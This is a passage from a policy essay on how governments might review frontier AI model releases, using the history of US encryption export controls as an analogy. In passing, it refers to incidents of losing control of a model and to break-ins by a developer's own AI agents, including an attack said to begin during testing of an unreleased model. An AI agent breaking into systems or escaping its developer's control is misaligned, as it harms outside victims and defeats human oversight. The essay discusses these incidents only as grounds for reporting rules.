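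In closed-court review, a judge examines secret evidence in private. American courts have some experience with such disputes. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, to sell wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit, the same court that upheld Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon contracts, held in 2014 that Ralls had a right to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. The court did not consider whether the president was right about the danger. A law on frontier models could go further and let company lawyers with security clearances see the secret evidence, so that the judge would not hear only the government's account of it.

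Limiting how officials can use what a review reveals would protect the developer after it discloses. Aviation offers a good model. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration invited pilots to report their own mistakes, but many feared it would punish them. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, has received the reports and removed the names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime. A developer could get similar protection for problems it reported promptly, and the law could forbid officials to use a review's findings in a contract dispute or pass them to a competitor.

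### What would bind the developer

Auditing a company's evidence makes it more likely that someone will notice if the company discloses as little as it can. But an auditor who sees only what the company selects adds little. Amodei's proposal to give evaluators "employee-like access", quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), would let them find things the company had not chosen to show them.

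The value of a duty to report incidents depends on how the law defines an incident. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) counts loss of control of a frontier model and theft of its weights even if no one is killed or injured, whereas California's law requires death or injury. Break-ins by a developer's own agents could therefore qualify under the federal bill. The Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report, but it leaves out incidents during structured testing and models that the developer has not yet offered to others. Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which apparently prompted the bill. The bill might not have covered that attack, because it began inside a test with an unreleased model.

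Developers can be penalized through liability instead of fines. The SAFE draft would make them liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. A company that had to pay for such damage would have a reason to prevent it even if no official was watching, although victims would still have to trace the attack to its source.

### Which devices the two arrangements contain

| Device | June order | September accord |
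|---|---|---|
| Statute | No: the president can revoke it | No: it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law |
| Public threshold | No: classified | No threshold |
| Release by default at the deadline | Partly: access lasts up to 30 days, with no rule for what follows | No government review, so no deadline |
| Closed-court review | No: no enforceable rights | No |
| Limits on using the findings | Partly: a mention of "use" requirements, which it leaves undefined | No |
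| Audited evidence | Partly: officials can test the model, but nobody audits the developer | Partly: an external auditor, whose reports can stay private |
| Incident duties | No | No duty to tell anyone outside the company |
| Penalties for the developer | No | None of its own, though the FTC could act on a broken public promise |

Neither arrangement binds the state to much. Section 4 of the June order, as published in the Federal Register, does direct the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but that doesn't threaten a developer that tells the government too little.

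The accord does more to bind developers, and its force might grow. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. But only the developers accept duties under the accord, and the model gives reason to worry about such one-sided arrangements. A company that thinks its audit reports might help the government build a case against it has a reason to hire an auditor who writes little down.

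### From encryption licences to self-classification

The United States has already moved one sensitive technology, encryption, from case-by-case control to rules that companies mostly apply themselves. Until 1996 the government treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. The department consulted the NSA, which wanted to keep reading foreign messages.

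Exporters learned roughly what officials would accept. From 1992, mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits could get a quick review. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough to try them all, and in 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke one in about eight days with a network of workstations. Some decisions were hard to explain. In 1994 officials let the engineer Philip Karn export a textbook that contained encryption code, but not a disk with the same code.

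Officials also used licences to win concessions from companies. In late 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules. For two years, companies could export stronger products, with 56-bit keys, if they promised to develop "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain the keys. The James Madison Institute fears this kind of bargain for AI models.

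In 1992 the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. He sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held first that source code is speech, and later that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on it. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that they had no firm deadline for deciding applications, and that applicants had no proper access to a court.

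The ruling never became a lasting precedent. On 16 September 1999 the White House announced that it would relax the controls, and two weeks later the Ninth Circuit withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case. Bernstein challenged the new rules until 2003, when Patel dismissed the case after the government said it would not enforce parts of the rules.

The rules of January 2000 let companies export encryption of any key length to most customers after one technical review. People who published source code only had to notify the government. Today, a company whose product needs a review can generally ship it to most customers 30 days after filing a complete request, even if officials have not replied, though officials can pause the 30-day count by asking questions. In 2010 the Commerce Department let companies classify most ordinary products themselves and report them once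 a year. Tools for breaking encryption and some network equipment still need a review.

### Why officials gave up discretion, and how far the case carries over

Officials relaxed the controls because the controls had become less useful, not because officials had come to trust exporters. In June 1999 a survey led by Lance Hoffman of George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, so customers who couldn't get an American product could often buy a foreign one. The controls were also doing more harm, because American companies were losing sales and online commerce needed strong encryption. More than half of the House had sponsored a bill to end most of the controls, and a recent Ninth Circuit decision had shown that the government might lose in court.

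In the model's terms, T had fallen and the expected penalty had risen, so trust between the two sides no longer mattered much. The NSA also had alternatives. Documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that it had worked covertly to weaken commercial encryption. A state that gives up a formal power may pursue the same aim by other means, so there is good reason to write limits on use into a law on frontier models.

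The lesson from encryption about foreign competition applies only partly to AI. Foreign encryption was often as good as American encryption, but the leading Chinese AI models still trail American ones by several months. While that gap lasts, officials gain something by holding back an American model. If it closes, they will have less reason to insist on discretion over releases, and developers will have a stronger case for self-certification.

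Controls on encryption were also harder to enforce. A competent student could write a strong encryption program in an afternoon, but only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, and most of them keep their models on machines they control. Because controls on AI are more workable, officials are under less pressure to give them up. The risks also differ, since strong encryption mostly protects its users, while a model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders.

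Bernstein's argument would work best for a researcher or company that wants to publish code. It is weaker for model weights, which nobody reads to learn an idea, and weaker still for paid access, where nothing is published. The government might also have a better defense today, because it could cite a specific danger rather than a general wish to read foreign messages. His complaints about procedure apply to AI models much more easily, since they don't depend on whether a model counts as speech.

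A single review made sense for encryption because a product with a 128-bit key will still have one next year, and the maker can state the key's length. A model's abilities have to be measured, and they can change after the review. Self-classification would therefore suit minor updates to a model that reviewers already know, but anything that adds a dangerous ability would need a new review.

Encryption policy took about eight years to get from Bernstein's first application to the single review, and ten more to reach self-classification for most products. The delay did little to endanger the United States, though it left weak "export" settings in web software that researchers could still exploit in 2015. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so they and the agencies don't have 18 years to find out which reviews are unnecessary.
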